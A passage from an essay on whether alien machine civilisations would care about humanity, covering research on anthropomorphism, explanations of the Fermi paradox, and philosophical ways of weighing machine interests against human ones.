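Trying harder to be original helps only partly. In *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, Ward and Sifonis (1997) told one group to imagine creatures as wildly different from Earth animals as they could. This group varied the number of eyes and limbs more than other participants did, but its creatures were just as likely to be symmetrical and to have the standard senses and limbs.

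*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects that the materials in such experiments may themselves prompt familiar examples. The word "animal", for instance, may make people think of dogs. A third group in the 1997 study partly tests this objection, because their instructions asked only for things that might live on another planet. More of these people left out the standard senses and limbs, but 75% still included standard senses. The wording seems to explain some of the effect but leave much of it unexplained.

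All this concerns bodies, and someone who can't imagine an animal without eyes might still be good at imagining unfamiliar motives. But Ward and others also found that people gave an alien a more human body when the instructions described it as intelligent. That is a problem for anyone thinking about postbiological civilisations, since intelligence is almost the only thing we assume about them.

### God and the supercomputer

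In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996), Justin Barrett and Frank Keil asked students what they believed about God, or would believe if God existed. Of the 18 who answered, 17 agreed that God knows everything, can read minds and can do several mental tasks at once.

The same students listened to short stories and then judged whether statements had appeared in them. In one story, a boy traps his leg between two rocks in a river and prays. God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world, but before long pushes one of the rocks aside. The story doesn't say that God finished answering the first prayer before helping the boy, and someone who really thinks of God as doing many things at once has no reason to remember it as saying so.

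When recalling eight stories, students wrongly accepted 61% of the statements that gave God a human limit, such as having to be in one place or attend to one thing at a time. They answered correctly on about 86% of the ordinary facts.

This test is flawed because the correct answer to every question about God was "no", so anybody who tends to say yes when unsure would seem to have humanised God. A further experiment avoided this problem by asking thirteen new students to rewrite four of the stories in their own words. Of the 52 versions, 26 added human limits that weren't in the original. One student wrote, "The noise was so loud God couldn't hear the birds." Only two versions added anything that made God less like a person.

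The most interesting character for the question of machine civilisations is Uncomp, a supercomputer that Barrett and Keil invented for comparison. In their description, the United Nations of the distant future has covered every square centimetre of the Earth with Uncomp's microscopic sensors. Uncomp has no central processor or particular location, and it does many things in many places at once. Fifteen students heard this description twice, and 14 of them then answered every question in a quiz about it correctly. They then heard the same stories with Uncomp in God's role, and wrongly accepted about half of the statements that described it as human-like. Some remembered Uncomp moving from place to place, although they had correctly answered minutes earlier that it couldn't.

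Time pressure and poor memory can't be the whole explanation. In another version of the experiment, the students had the stories in front of them and no time limit. The table shows how often they correctly rejected the human-like statements, divided by their accuracy on the ordinary ones.

| Main character | Score |
|---|---|
| Superman | 46% |
| God, with instructions to imagine a being "radically different from a human" | 56% |
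| God | 62% |
| Three invented beings, with descriptions of their powers to hand | 92% |

The differences between the first three scores are small enough to be due to chance. Telling people to imagine something radically different from a human had no measurable effect, but giving them a specific description of the being's powers that they could check as they went along worked. Schneider's warning against failures of imagination is sensible, but on this evidence it alone won't prevent them.

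### Did the stories cause the mistake?

The historian of religion Peter Westh thinks the students attributed human limits to God because the wording of the stories implied them. In *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, Westh (2011) points to the sentence about the two prayers, which begins with "Though". The word makes sense there only if answering one prayer would normally get in the way of answering another. The phrase "before long" suggests that God needed time to get to the river.

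Westh also has an answer to the 92%. People who could consult a description of the invented beings had a strong opposing cue, which could outweigh the wording of the stories. He suggests repeating the experiment without the leading words, and expects that people would then humanise God less but probably not stop.

This is a good objection to the idea that people have a human-like concept of God and fall back on it under pressure. It is less reassuring about how people imagine aliens, because they usually do that by telling stories. "They reach our solar system, look us over and decide we aren't worth the trouble" has the same features as the story of the boy in the river. It puts the civilisation in one place, looking at one thing and making one decision at one moment. A mind spread over 1,000 light years couldn't do any of this in the way the sentence suggests.

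Heiphetz (2015) reviews other evidence that adults clearly distinguish God's mind from human minds when asked directly, but much less in their implicit responses, which resemble what children say. Proposed explanations include that people start from a human mind and adjust too little, that they learned a human-like picture of God in childhood, or that thinking of God this way is a by-product of evolution. Barlev (2019) mentions a related suggestion that people first form their ideas of extraordinary beings by adapting their concept of a person.

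In one study in *Attributes of God* (2016), people attributed psychological properties to God more often than bodily ones. If people think about machines in a similar way, they may readily accept that an alien computer has no stomach but still assume that it gets bored.

### Why people see minds like their own

In *On Seeing Human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors determine how much people anthropomorphise. The first is what they know. People have only ever been human, so they rely on that experience unless they have something better to go on. The second is the wish to predict and control things. A driver whose car keeps stalling may decide that it is in a bad mood because this seems to explain the problem. The third is the wish for company, which should make lonely people more likely to find a personality in a pet or a gadget.

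All three factors apply to people who think about aliens. Humans are the only technological species we know. We have no evidence about any others, so it is tempting to assume they have familiar motives. People who ask whether we are alone in the universe often hope we aren't. The third factor should mostly lead people to imagine aliens who want to meet us, but the first can lead them to imagine aliens with any human motive, including boredom and contempt.

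Chatbots let researchers study how people attribute minds to real machines. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported in 2024 that about two-thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have at least some capacity for experience, and that people who used it more tended to attribute more to it. In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year. By their measure, the metaphors became 34% more human-like in that time.

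Neither result proves that people are wrong about chatbots, which did become better at conversation. But using a chatbot teaches people very little about how it works, so familiarity doesn't necessarily correct a false impression. Years of messages from an alien machine might also leave a false impression uncorrected, especially if it wrote well.

### From bat-people to radio

*Imagining the Alien* gives historical examples of people imagining other beings as like themselves. People gave the gods their own clothes, technology and ignorance of physics. In 1835 the newspaper *The Sun* reported that furry people with bat-like wings lived on the Moon. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli thought he saw lines on Mars and called them channels, which translators turned into "canals". The lines were an optical illusion, but Percival Lowell mapped them and believed they were the irrigation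 system of an advanced civilisation.

Once people had invented radio, they imagined that Martians had it too. Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all believed they had picked up signals from Mars, and Marconi thought the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code. But the signals they were studying were at frequencies that can't get through the Earth's upper atmosphere. In fiction, H. G. Wells's Martians invaded as imperial powers did, and later aliens reflected Cold War fears. One essay suggests that AI is now taking the Martians' place.

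Imagined aliens kept changing as human technology and politics changed, although nobody had learned anything about real ones, so the changes must have come from the people who imagined them. The essay chooses its examples to make this point and names exceptions, including Lem, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss.

### What is a biased intuition worth?

An old civilisation could still be curious about us, even if people imagine it that way for a bad reason. Many of Ward's subjects drew eyes because they were thinking of animals they knew. But eyes have evolved independently dozens of times on Earth, because light carries a lot of useful information, so alien animals may well have them.

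Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that an old civilisation would be curious about us, and then learns that a thoughtful friend expects it to be. If the friend would have expected this whatever the truth was, the chance stays at 50%. If the friend had a 90% chance of expecting curiosity where it existed and an 80% chance where it didn't, the figure rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. It could fall below 50% only if people were more likely to expect curiosity where there was none than where it existed, and the experiments give no reason to think that.

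If people start from a human mind and adjust too little, then real alien minds are probably less like ours than we imagine. This gives some support to the claim that their goals would be different, but we can't infer from it how they would differ. A machine that used whole star systems to study young civilisations would be as far from human curiosity as one that never looked at them, so correcting for human bias can't by itself show that they would ignore us.

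### The opposite mistake

Scientists who study animals have argued about these errors for more than a century. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan laid down the rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him discover the trick by accident while putting his head through the railings, and gradually get quicker at it. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

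Morgan's canon is difficult to apply to an alien machine. Nobody has watched one make its first attempts at a task, as Morgan watched Tony, and it isn't obvious which of its faculties would count as higher. A simple drive to look at anything new seems more basic than a calculation of what each observation is worth. If astronomers found a probe that had been watching the Earth, the canon might therefore lead them to explain its behaviour by curiosity rather than by the calculation that Yudkowsky and Soares expect of a superintelligence.

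The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that fear of anthropomorphism had led scientists to make the opposite error of refusing to see human-like traits in animals that may have them. He called this anthropodenial. He described a chimpanzee called Georgia who would fill her mouth with water when visitors approached, wait among the other chimpanzees as if nothing were happening, and then spray whoever came close. De Waal argued that when such close relatives behave as we would, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes cause the behaviour.

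Inferring another mind's traits from our own depends on shared ancestry. Humans and chimpanzees inherited much of their psychology from the same ancestors, but we have no known common ancestor with the builders of an alien machine. Anyone who thinks the machine would be curious needs another reason, such as evidence that it faces a problem that curiosity solves. Octopuses seem to face such a problem.

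In *Comparative Psychology Meets Evolutionary Biology* (2005), the philosopher Elliott Sober sees no general reason to think that crediting a mind with a trait it lacks is a worse error than denying it a trait it has. A rule that guards against only one of these errors will tend to produce more of the other. Where there is no evidence either way, the right answer is that we don't know, so an astronomer has no more basis for calling aliens incurious than for calling them curious.

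We also cannot avoid the two errors by refusing to project anything. If Davidson is right, an interpreter who assumed they had nothing in common with a speaker could never begin to interpret what the speaker said.

### Is indifference a human attitude?

People often present indifferent aliens as the way to avoid anthropomorphism. *Imagining the Alien* contrasts gods and film aliens, who meddle in human affairs, with advanced minds that may have little or no interest in us. One of its examples is *Roadside Picnic*, a 1972 novel by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky in which aliens stop on Earth, ignore everyone and leave behind bits of technology, which people pick over like ants over the crumbs from a picnic.

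But the visitors in this comparison still behave exactly as a human family does towards insects. Schneider's ant and Shostak's goldfish have the same problem, because in each comparison we predict what a machine would do from how we feel about a small animal.

Arthur C. Clarke's aliens became less interested in us over the years. In *Childhood's End* (1953), they bring gifts and want something in return. In *2001* (1968), they help and ask for nothing. In *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973), their ship passes through the solar system without responding to anyone. Clarke had no more evidence about real aliens in 1973 than in 1953, though his later ones may be more believable.

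People ignore ants partly because human attention is limited. Someone who spends an afternoon watching an anthill can't use that time to do a tax return. Students wrongly assumed that God and Uncomp had the same limit. A civilisation that could follow a billion subjects at once wouldn't have to neglect one to look at another. Its energy would still be finite, and it might decide that we weren't worth even a billionth of it, but that decision would depend on the value of information about us, not on our size.

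"Beneath notice" also implies rank. People who ignore their inferiors are often asserting their status, and status matters to animals that live in groups and compete for food, mates and allies. Schneider may be right that old civilisations wouldn't care about us, but the comparison with the ant isn't a reason to believe it.

### Stating a prediction properly

Barrett and Keil's invented beings suggest a practical first step: writing down what the imagined mind is like. The mind might, for example, have no single location, attend to millions of things at once and never tire. People can then check each prediction against the description. This guards only against contradicting the description, not against errors in it. The students' 92% measured how faithfully they followed the experimenters' description, but for a real civilisation we would have to guess at the description.

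Anyone predicting what a machine civilisation would want should state which human trait they are projecting and why a machine would have it too. For example, the prediction that machines would want energy projects the human desire for resources, and the reason for expecting machines to share it is that more energy serves most open-ended goals. That reason doesn't cover a machine whose goal was already complete, which might want only enough energy to keep things that way.

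The claim that "they would be bored by us" should be limited to civilisations that are curious only about what they can still learn to predict. Human boredom seems to push people away from activities that have stopped teaching or rewarding them. A machine rewarded for learning progress, as Schmidhuber proposed, would have something similar, but one that wanted a complete record of every civilisation would not.

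The prediction that a machine civilisation would look down on us is harder to defend. Human contempt probably comes largely from competition for rank. A single mind that had never had an equal would never have competed for rank, so anyone who predicts contempt would have to argue that the machine inherited it from its builders.

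## What the lack of visible aliens says about their motives

Astronomers could settle some of these questions by finding another civilisation, but they have no confirmed sign of one. Many people treat this absence as evidence about motives. If old civilisations exist but we see none, perhaps they don't want to meet us.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) recounts that in 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos about alien civilisations, "Where are they?" The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between how long civilisations have had to spread through the galaxy and the lack of any trace of them. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), the astrophysicist Michael Hart calculated that a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have to set out with about nine times its own weight in fusion fuel, which he considered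 modest. If every colony sent out ships of its own, settlers could cross most of the galaxy, which is about ten billion years old, in 650,000 years, or roughly twice that if they paused between voyages.

Astronomers have also looked for signs further away. A Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that collects its light, would give off infrared waste heat. The astronomer Robin Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, reviews two recent searches that listed 54 and seven candidates, none of them confirmed. But he notes that people have done little direct searching for alien objects on the Moon or Mars.

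Some explanations of the silence don't involve motives. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) finds that several civilisations lasting between about 5,000 and 100,000 years could exist in the galaxy, and even overlap in time, without ever detecting one another. That explanation doesn't apply to civilisations a billion years old, so people who believe in them tend to explain the silence by what those civilisations want.

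### The zoo hypothesis

The radio astronomer John Ball proposed the best-known explanation of this kind in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973). He suggested that aliens may be almost everywhere but have set us aside "as part of a wilderness area or zoo". He predicted that we would never find them, because they don't want us to and have the technology to prevent it (quoted in Centauri Dreams). An empty galaxy would look the same, so our failure to find anyone can't confirm his hypothesis.

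The zoo hypothesis requires quite specific motives. The aliens must care enough about us, or about places like the Earth, to give up using the solar system. They must prefer leaving us undisturbed to talking to us. They must also be willing to stop others from interfering, or the zoo wouldn't last long. Scientific curiosity or a belief that contact harms young cultures could explain the first two motives.

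Ball's later paper *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1985) lists ten possible answers to Fermi's question, from "there are no other civilizations" to the existence of a god. Two are versions of the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens study us discreetly. Ball supports them with Kuiper and Morris's argument that full contact would end our own development, and adds that he would rather do research than be a "perpetual pupil". This is a human researcher's preference, which many scientists would share, but Ball gives no reason why a machine would respect it.

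Another answer on Ball's list is that they know about us and don't care. He called this likely but very unpopular, because people like to feel important. He thought it most probable that different civilisations take different attitudes. But that is a problem for his own zoo hypothesis, since a single civilisation that wanted to talk to us could end the isolation the others were maintaining.

### Indifference and withdrawal

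If old civilisations are indifferent to us, that explains why none has contacted us, but not why we see no sign of them. An indifferent civilisation would have no reason to hide. If it enclosed thousands of stars, it would still give off waste heat, and if it wanted raw materials, it might have taken the Earth apart before we evolved. Anyone who explains the lack of visible aliens by indifference therefore also needs a reason why old civilisations don't build things we would notice, such as Ćirković's argument that machines lose the biological motives for expansion.

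Olev Vinn (2026) gives a more radical reason in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, a paper in *Cosmos and History*. Vinn defines civilisation as a set of technologies that help intelligent beings exist, think and explore. Humans write because they forget things, for example, and build microscopes because they can't see bacteria. Vinn imagines an unlimited intellect that is immortal, remembers and senses everything, and communicates perfectly with other minds. It would not need any of these tools. He presumes that all successful technological civilisations eventually create minds close to this ideal and then abandon their technology, though he allows that such minds might also arise without a technological stage. If so, the lack of signs of technology might be "evidence of maturity".

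A machine could plausibly build into itself much of what we keep outside ourselves, such as libraries and telescopes. But a telescope inside a mind still has to collect light, and a memory still has to be stored in something. Any physical mind also needs energy to think and has to get rid of the heat. Vinn's unlimited intellect escapes these requirements only because he stipulates that it has no limits. A mind close to that ideal might need no separate machines and still give off enough heat to be visible to an infrared telescope.

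Other writers suggest that civilisations turn inward or wait. In John Smart's transcension hypothesis, they move towards ever denser and more efficient computation instead of spreading outward. In the aestivation hypothesis, they save their energy until the universe is colder and computation more efficient, though critics dispute the physics. Both proposals assume that old minds have a fairly definite goal, to compute as much as possible, so they fit poorly with the claim that we can't know what such minds want.

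Some civilisations might also be active in ways that we don't recognise. *Imagining the Alien* points out that searches for radio and laser signals assume that aliens want to announce themselves, and that they would do it with mid-20th-century technology in a form we can understand. If such a search fails, that is evidence against aliens who send these signals, but we learn very little about any others.

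### Boredom and fear in an ordinary galaxy

Corbet thinks most of these explanations are too dramatic and, following his principle of "radical mundanity", prefers the least extreme one. He supposes that technology levels off somewhat above ours, without faster-than-light travel or Dyson spheres, and that the galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations at that level.

His evidence for a plateau includes the slowing of Moore's law and a fall in American energy use per person since 1979. This is weak support, because a species that has had industry for less than three centuries can't easily tell a plateau from a pause. His figure of 100,000 civilisations is also a guess. It is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 and ten billion, which he takes as the loosest limits.

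Corbet suggests that civilisations could explore the galaxy with robotic probes but would lose interest. After meeting enough civilisations much like their own, they would expect little from the next one, and a probe could still malfunction and become dangerous. Corbet calls the number of meetings after which they stop *N*-ennui and suggests a value of 100. In his model, probes spreading at a thousandth of the speed of light would meet 100 civilisations within about 1.85 million years and 1,800 light years. Each civilisation would by then have explored about 0.1% of the galaxy.

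This would limit how far each civilisation explores, but it might not leave the Earth unvisited. If 100,000 civilisations each explored a different 0.1% of the galaxy, an average planet would lie inside 100 of these regions. Corbet could reply that many civilisations would learn about their neighbours by picking up stray radio signals, and never send probes. He also expects them to find us duller than they find one another, since we haven't reached the plateau. But his argument needs every civilisation to hold back, and he admits that this may be its weakest part.

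### Hart's objection

Hart had identified this weakness in 1975. He considered the suggestion that advanced beings care about spiritual contemplation, not space travel. That might explain why the inhabitants of a planet orbiting Vega didn't visit us in 600,000 BC. But their descendants in 599,000 BC might have had other interests, as might those in 598,000 BC. Even if their interests never changed, the explanation wouldn't cover civilisations near Procyon, Sirius or Altair. A motive can explain the absence of visitors only if it holds for every civilisation that could have come here, throughout its history.

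Suppose there are 1,000 independent civilisations and each has a 99% chance of being uninterested in us. The chance that all of them are uninterested is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. On average, ten of them would be interested. The table shows how this depends on the number of civilisations.

| Number of civilisations | All uninterested, if each is 90% likely to be | If each is 99% likely | If each is 99.9% likely |
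|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

Time has the same effect, because even a small yearly chance that a civilisation's interests will change adds up over millions of years. This part of the objection is weaker against machines that protect their goals from change. The part about many civilisations still holds, because protecting a civilisation's goals doesn't make them more like those of other civilisations.

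Hart concluded that we are probably the first civilisation in the galaxy. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations*, conclude that other civilisations are either deliberately hiding or extremely rare, if they exist at all. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) reaches the same two possibilities because life on Earth has evolved for billions of years without obvious interference. Indifferent civilisations would have had no reason to leave it alone.

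But the zoo hypothesis is open to Hart's objection as well. In passages quoted in *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024), Crawford and Schulze-Makuch point out that independently evolved civilisations would all have to agree on the same rules, perhaps for billions of years. They would also have to hide their waste heat and the debris of their space travel. The astronomer Amri Wandel has suggested that aliens might care only about technological societies, and so would need to hide for at most a few thousand years. But that doesn't explain why none of them settled on Earth before it had a technological society.

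Hart's argument also has a gap, because an interested civilisation might not leave any sign that we would notice. Suppose only one interested civilisation in a hundred would have left a noticeable sign by now. If there are 1,000 civilisations, each with a 1% chance of being interested, the chance that we see nothing is then about 90%. Hart was thinking mainly of colonists, who would be hard to miss, and his argument is much weaker for civilisations that only want to look.

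### Could they all have the same reason?

The figure of 0.004% also assumes that the civilisations are independent. If a thousand people each independently have a 99% chance of staying at home tonight, about ten will go out, but a blizzard might keep everyone in.

One early civilisation might have set the rules for all the others. Thomas Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, simulated when civilisations appear and found that the earliest could have been alone in the galaxy for a very long time. A civilisation with a head start of many millions of years might influence all those that came later.

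The astronomer Duncan Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, tested this idea with a simple model. He placed civilisations at random in a ring of the galaxy, with random starting dates and lifetimes. A newcomer joined an existing group only if the founder's signals could reach it before it developed its own technology. Otherwise it started a new group with its own customs. In the model, 500 civilisations formed a single group only if they lasted more than about 250,000 years on average and arose close together in time. When starting dates were spread over about 100 million years and civilisations lasted 100,000 years, almost every civilisation was on its own unless there were more than 300.

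Long gaps between civilisations weaken Hair's proposal if the first dies out before the second appears. Forgan found that even one ancient, long-lived civilisation wouldn't unite the whole galaxy. A machine civilisation that survived those gaps might do better, since a signal needs less than 70,000 years to cross Forgan's ring and most latecomers would have heard from it. But latecomers could hear a rule without obeying it, and enforcing one across that distance is slow. Forgan also allows that the Earth may lie within the territory of one clique that opposes contact.

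If someone enforces a rule against contact, the silence is evidence only of the enforcer's motives. The others might badly want to talk to us. Their silence would not be evidence that they were indifferent, just as slowing down for a police car is not evidence that a driver dislikes speed.

All civilisations might instead face the same constraints. Corbet argues that if science sets a limit on what technology can do, the limit applies to everyone, whatever their biology or society. This is the most convincing explanation for why civilisations might behave alike, because it doesn't assume that they think alike. For the same reason, it leaves their motives unknown. If nobody can build a probe that survives the journey, the lack of probes doesn't show that nobody wants to send one. Similarly, if predators destroy every civilisation that makes itself conspicuous, as Kent suggested, the survivors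 will be quiet even if many of them are curious.

### Strange minds and shared indifference

The more varied alien minds could be, the harder it is to claim that none of them is interested in us. This is a problem for people who expect old machines to ignore us, because they usually say that such machines would be extremely unlike us. If minds can differ that much from ours, they can also differ from one another, and civilisations with different kinds of mind are less likely to share an attitude than civilisations that think alike.

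The best reply is that very different minds could ignore us for unrelated reasons, without sharing an attitude of indifference. If there are enough possible goals and few of them have anything to do with us, these minds may just have no reason to care. Almost none of the world's stamp collectors, mountaineers and violinists have ever been to a particular car park in Leeds, although nobody organised them to stay away.

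A lack of interest in humans would explain why no machine civilisation visits for our sake. It explains the absence of other visible activity less well, because a civilisation can fill the galaxy for reasons unrelated to us. Many goals would give a machine reasons to gather energy and matter, or to keep copies of itself elsewhere. The more varied the goals are, the more likely it is that at least one civilisation had such a reason and acted on it.

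### Quiet machines

A civilisation might also spread without our noticing. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), Sergey Ivliev describes what could happen once machines can maintain and extend industry beyond their home planet with little help from living beings. His figures are rough estimates, not simulation results. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors near the Earth's orbit would receive in about nine hours. A civilisation that launched one probe a year could reach each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years over a programme of 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

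Ivliev argues that such a programme would be rational as a form of insurance. Let *p* be the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys a civilisation confined to one place, *V* the value it puts on its own survival and on preserving what it knows, and *c* the cost of the probes as a share of its energy budget. Sending them is worthwhile if

*pV* > *c*

If *p* is 1% and the civilisation values its survival as much as its entire energy budget (*V* = 1), it should be willing to spend up to 1% of that budget. One probe a year would take less than a billionth of the budget Ivliev assumes. Ivliev is answering the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, who suggested in 2026 that rational AI would give up on galactic expansion if the motives for it were mainly prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige, but sees no reason why every AI would refuse to make backups.

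The formula leaves out some possible drawbacks, such as the risk that a distant copy might change its goals and become a rival. A civilisation might fear this far more than it minds the energy use. But Ivliev's argument requires only that some civilisations accept the risk. He expects them to use small machines that hibernate for long periods, rarely transmit and keep away from living worlds, because a careful AI would want to limit waste and danger. We could detect a civilisation that used most of the starlight in its galaxy. A survey with the infrared space telescope WISE found no obvious cases, but it couldn't have found machines like these.

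Ivliev gives four possible reasons why we know of no such probes: no civilisation with this ability arose near enough to reach us, such civilisations spread more thinly than expected, their machines are here and we haven't noticed, or shared restraint keeps even quiet probes away. He prefers the first, since it doesn't require secrecy or agreement between civilisations. That is reasonable, but his own model makes the conclusion hard to support, because the quieter the machines are, the less we can infer from not having seen them. Hardly anyone has looked for a dormant 10-kilogram object on an asteroid. The galaxy might therefore look the same to us whether it was full of curious machines of this kind or indifferent ones.

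### If nobody is there

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues that we never had good grounds to expect other civilisations. Given how little scientists know about the origin of life and intelligence, we may well be alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe. This can be true even when the average estimate is high. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that galaxies like ours contain 1,000 civilisations or, on average, a thousandth of one. Their average estimate is about 500, but they should still think there is about a one in two chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

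Suppose, for simplicity, that there are either no other civilisations or 1,000 of them, and that both are equally likely before we consider the silence. If there are 1,000, there is a 10% chance that a common cause keeps them all out of sight. Otherwise, each independently has a 99% chance of staying out of sight. The silence then raises the chance that we are alone from 50% to about 91%. It raises the chance that there are 1,000 civilisations with a common reason to stay out of sight from 5% to only about 9%. That reason might be indifference, but it might equally be fear, a law or a limit on what anyone can build.

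Other starting figures would give a different result, and nobody knows which figures are right. The number of civilisations and their motives are also hard to separate. Corbet expects a civilisation with few neighbours to be very interested in each new one, because it would have met so few. So if old civilisations are rare, they may be much more curious about us than Schneider supposes, but too far away for us to know.

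Crawford and Schulze-Makuch think that if we keep exploring, we might be able to tell within half a century whether aliens are hiding from us, as the zoo hypothesis proposes, or the galaxy is empty. We would learn more from a single dead probe on the Moon about what its makers wanted than we have from the silence so far, especially if its cameras were pointing at the Earth.

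## Can their interests be weighed against ours?

Even if we learned from a dead probe exactly what its makers wanted, we would still have to decide how much those wants should count. Suppose again that an old civilisation wants a star system left undisturbed for a ten-million-year measurement, and humans want to settle there. We can't measure the worth of either aim by observation or experiment, so this section relies on philosophical arguments.

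### Raz's test

In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for whether two things are strictly incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one. Raz thought it wouldn't, so the careers can't be equally good.

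We can apply the same test to the star system. If neither the settlement nor the measurement seems better, we improve the settlement slightly, perhaps by adding a lake. If the settlement with the lake still isn't better than the measurement, the original settlement and the measurement weren't equally good.

Some philosophers explain such cases in other ways. Perhaps one career is better and we don't know which. Or perhaps "better" is vague, like "bald", and has no definite answer in borderline cases. Ruth Chang thinks two things can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her example in *The Possibility of Parity* is Mozart and Michelangelo, who in her view are on a par in creativity. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, she calls two things "incomparable" only if none of these four relations holds between them, so for her a pair that passes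 Raz's test may still be comparable.

Ignorance is the biggest problem for the test when one of the aims belongs to an alien. Someone who barely understands the measurement will hesitate to rank it against anything, and will still hesitate after a lake is added to the settlement. The test will then seem to show that the two aims are incomparable, when the person just doesn't know enough to compare them. So anyone who says that a machine's goals are beyond human understanding has little basis for adding that they are strictly incomparable with ours.

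### Different goals can still be ranked

Raz's chooser is one person with one set of human goals, so strict incomparability doesn't require strange minds. Strange goals can also be easy to rank against ours. If the paperclip maker had to kill ten million people to get its metal, almost everyone would readily say that the deaths mattered more than the paperclips.

Which of two aims ranks higher can depend on the standard we use to compare them. The measurement might add more to knowledge than the settlement but support fewer lives.

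Chang argues that even if two values are incomparable in general, a very good example of one may be comparable with a very poor example of the other. For example, a complete theory of physics is surely worth more than one lukewarm cup of coffee, even if nobody can rank knowledge against pleasure in the abstract.

Chang uses a similar idea to defend her view of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. She thinks one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. If she is right, we could start with a measurement too crude to be worth an empty star system, improve it one decimal place at a time, and never reach one that was incomparable with the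 settlement. Critics dispute this argument, and small steps can add up, as they do when a man goes bald by losing one hair at a time.

People sometimes say "incomparable" when they mean "far better". Someone who refuses to compare friendship with money usually thinks friendship is worth more. But Chang notes that incomparability is symmetrical, so money would be just as incomparable with friendship. Similarly, a person who calls an ancient machine civilisation's aims "beyond comparison" with ours may mean that they are much more important, a ranking that needs its own argument.

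### How much does each side gain?

One natural way to compare the two aims is by welfare, meaning how well lives go for those who live them. We would then need to know how much the machine gains by getting its way and how much the humans lose.

Choices can show how strongly an agent wants one thing compared with another. Suppose a woman has no preference between a certain holiday in Wales and a gamble with a 70% chance of a holiday in Italy and a 30% chance of staying at home. If we score Italy 1 and home 0, Wales scores 0.7. But scoring Italy 100, home 0 and Wales 70 would describe her choices equally well. The same is true of a machine, so their choices don't show how many of its units equal one of hers.

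Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain that comparing different agents therefore requires some further rule. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, the best option is the one with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. For one human and one machine, the sum is

*w*ₕ*u*ₕ + *w*ₘ*u*ₘ

where *u*ₕ and *u*ₘ are the utilities of the human and the machine, and *w*ₕ and *w*ₘ are the weights. The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be.

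An equal-range rule sets each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, then gives both parties the same weight. An experience rule gives more weight to whichever party has more experience. If the machine thinks a million times faster than the human, it might have a million years of experience in one calendar year, so this rule would multiply its figures by a million. The table also includes a compromise in which the human settles one small moon and disturbs the measurement slightly.

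| Outcome | Human | Machine | Total by equal range | Total by experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full settlement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One small moon | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 700,000.6 |
| No settlement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The equal-range rule favours the compromise, but the experience rule favours keeping the human out. Under the experience rule, the human could have the moon only if this lowered the machine's figure by less than 0.0000006.

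Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be able to think at least thousands of times faster than we do, and perhaps millions. They argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. By that measure, eight billion people would still outweigh one machine that thought a million times faster than they did, and it would take 8,000 such machines to equal them.

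Very old minds might also be slow. If a mind were 1,000 light years across, and a signal had to cross it and return for each second's worth of human thought, each of those seconds would take at least 2,000 years. In a billion years, the mind would do at most 500,000 seconds' worth of thinking, or about six days. By the experience rule, one human life of 80 years would count about 5,000 times as much as the mind's entire billion years, unless its parts had faster experiences of their own.

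The equal-range rule avoids such extremes, but Shulman and Bostrom object that it might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person. It also ignores how intensely anyone feels, so a man whose best and worst outcomes are two flavours of tea would count as much as a man who might be tortured. And a powerful party has little reason to accept a rule that gives it no more weight than a weak party.

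We could instead base the weights on bargaining power, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that this comes "perilously close" to the view that might makes right. A civilisation a billion years ahead of us would have nearly all the power, so our interests would count for almost nothing.

The weights matter only when one side has to lose. If the machine could make its measurement equally well from the next star, full settlement would be best under either rule.

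### Minds with stronger claims than ours

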